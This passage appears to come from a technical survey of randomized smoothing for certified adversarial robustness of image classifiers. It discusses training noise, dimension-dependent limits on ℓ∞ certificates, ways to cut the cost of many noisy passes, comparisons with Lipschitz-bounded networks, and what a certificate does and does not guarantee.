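When the regions are close together, noisy training can fill the gaps between them. Suppose the data are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2.2. The positive class occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, and every other number is negative. The vote uses noise drawn evenly from an interval of length 4.1. The two positive intervals have a total length of 2.0, less than half of 4.1, so the positive class loses every vote. The error rate is 2.0/2.2, or 91%.

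If the base classifier is trained with noise drawn from an interval of length 0.5, it learns to label the gap between 1 and 1.2 positive, because most noisy training inputs there come from the positive intervals on either side. The positive region then runs from 0 to 2.2. Its length is more than half of 4.1, so the positive class wins every vote there. Only the gap is misclassified, and the error rate falls to 9%. The same training noise would not fill a gap 0.5 wide, and the positive class would still lose every vote.

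Pal and Sulam then trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, varying the training noise and the voting noise separately between 0 and 1. Adding some training noise always reduced errors on clean pictures, which they take as a sign that real classes have small interference distances. The best level of training noise often differed from the level of voting noise, although most developers set the two equal.

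The evidence about interference distance is indirect, because nobody knows how to measure it efficiently on real data. Training on noise may help real networks for the simpler reason that they cannot otherwise recognise noisy pictures, a problem that the theory assumes does not exist. The experiments also measured only clean accuracy.

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, using the method that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers. They found that noise-augmented training alone made networks more robust, and that voting was ineffective without it.

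### More pixels, weaker guarantees

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives guarantees in the ℓ2 norm, but many attacks limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm instead. Both are ℓp norms, which are computed by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the pth root. A larger p gives more weight to the biggest changes, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove a limit on the radius r that any smoothing method can certify from the class probabilities alone. For an input with d values,

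r ≤ C · min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

where C does not depend on d. When p is 2 or less, the limit stays the same however many values there are. When p is above 2, it shrinks as d grows, and for ℓ∞ it is proportional to 1/√d.

In the ℓ∞ case, an attacker can shift all d pixels by ε, which produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. The smoothing bound depends on that length divided by σ, and σ cannot be much larger than a large change to a single pixel, or the noise would hide that change. To keep the guarantee, ε therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Yang and colleagues prove that no other noise distribution avoids this, even one that varies from input to input. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, independently found the same dependence on d for a large class of noise distributions.

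An ℓ2 certificate from Gaussian smoothing becomes an ℓ∞ certificate when its radius is divided by √d. The table shows the effect for two image sizes.

| Picture | ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 2.3 levels | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 0.3 levels | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 does not cover even a change of one brightness level to every pixel. Covering a change of 8 levels would require a σ of at least 3.2, even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label.

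However, larger pictures can tolerate more noise, as the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports. Suppose a picture is enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a block of 16 identical ones. Averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large without losing information. The ℓ2 radius and √d both quadruple, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is unchanged.

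This does not contradict the theorem, which requires that inputs with a large difference between them remain distinguishable after noise is added. Yang and colleagues call that a mild condition, but under ℓ∞ it applies even to pictures that differ in only one pixel. A photograph classifier can usually ignore a single pixel, so the theorem may be too pessimistic for photographs.

The theorem also limits only what can be proved from class probabilities. It assumes the worst base classifier with those probabilities, and a real network may do much better. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers described earlier resisted many attacks far beyond their certified radii, although those attacks may have been too weak. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier to prove larger radii, but one method that does so is about 100 times slower.

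### Many passes for one answer

A vote over 100 noisy copies takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Certificates usually need 10,000 to 100,000 copies. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 copies each would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. A data centre can process many copies at once, but a small device may have to run them one after another.

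Park and colleagues run the full vote on the training pictures and train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the original pictures. They then measure how far the surrogate overestimates the winning share on a separate set of pictures, and subtract a fixed safety margin from its later predictions. If the surrogate predicts a share of 95%, a margin of 5 points reduces the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.82 to 0.64.

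The surrogate replaced up to 10,000 passes with one, and its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the full procedure's. Each noise level needs its own surrogate, and preparing one takes enough computation that it saves time only after about 100,000 queries. The guarantee applies to pictures drawn from the same source as those used to set the margin, so it does not cover an attacker's pictures. The surrogate is also an ordinary network that returns the label itself, so an attacker could try to fool it directly.

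*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy copies with a calculation based on one pass through the network. The method approximates the network's internal features as linear near the input and calculates how noise would spread the class scores. It then draws samples from a simple distribution that approximates the result, which takes far less computation than running the network again. On small devices, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

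The method's sampling bound covers only errors in sampling from the approximate distribution, so the certificate is only as good as the approximation, although the developers say that the method keeps the formal guarantee. The straight-line assumption is most accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. An ordinary vote can also overrule a thin region of errors around the input, whereas a calculation based on one point contains little information about what lies beyond that region.

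The quick check by Zargarbashi and colleagues, described earlier, cuts the total about 39-fold, from 2,000 passes to 51, 50 of which are still needed for the vote that chooses the label. They also tested a version that runs the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects a picture. It approved 72% of pictures, slightly more than the full certificate alone, but still needed 829 passes on average.

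In both versions, the 5% limit on false approvals applies to the average over all pictures, not to each class. With ten equally common classes, a 5% rate could mean that half of one class receives false approvals and no other class receives any. Since smoothing harms some classes more than others, a low average rate may hide a seriously high rate in some classes.

These methods save much less computation for a system that never computes certificates. The surrogate and the single-pass calculation could replace the vote, but that would remove the averaging that protects the label. The quick check does not replace the 50-copy vote.

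### Compared with deterministic networks

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues for deterministic networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, and scales them to a billion parameters. The paper objects to smoothing because its certificates can be wrong, usually with a probability of up to 0.1%, and take thousands of passes through the network to compute.

The objection about errors is less serious than the one about the amount of computation. When all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, lowering the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

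On ImageNet, smoothing's extra computation has brought considerably higher certified accuracy. Zargarbashi and colleagues used smoothing to certify correct labels for 56% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, and they cite 35% for a deterministic method from 2023. Smoothing needed 2,000 passes through the network per picture, compared with one for the deterministic method. The two methods used different networks, and the deterministic figure may be out of date. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic designs LOT and SLL did better than plain smoothing at a radius of 0.5.

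The case for smoothing is weaker without certificates. In the medical-image comparison, ordinary adversarial training matched or beat two smoothing methods without needing repeated noisy passes. Voting looks more worthwhile as an addition to an adversarially trained network. The defender must then decide whether the extra accuracy justifies several times the computation, which could instead be used for a larger network.

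### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, because a certified label can be wrong if an attacker has already pushed the picture far enough into the wrong class. A classifier that returns the same class for 75% of noisy copies of every input would certify everything it receives, but the certificates would be useless.

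Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing how far they need to search. Rotations and shifts of a picture usually fall outside the guarantee, and users who trust the word "certified" may neglect other precautions. The researchers think a missing certificate gives the most reliable practical information, because it indicates that the label may be easy to change.

Their argument is strongest when the size of the attacker's changes is unknown. If the defender knows that the changes have a length of at most 0.5, and the received picture has a certified radius above 0.5, then the classifier would have given the original picture the same label, though that label may be wrong.

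Smoothing without certificates has the same weakness, because the vote makes wrong labels as stable as right ones. There is no misleading guarantee, and there are no published radii for an attacker to use. But users also lose the warning that a label is fragile, unless the system abstains or reports the vote shares. Reporting them takes no extra computation, and a narrow majority means that a small perturbation might change the label. A wide majority shows only that the label is stable, so a defender still needs tests on correctly labelled data, under strong attacks and for each class separately, to find out how often the stable label is right.
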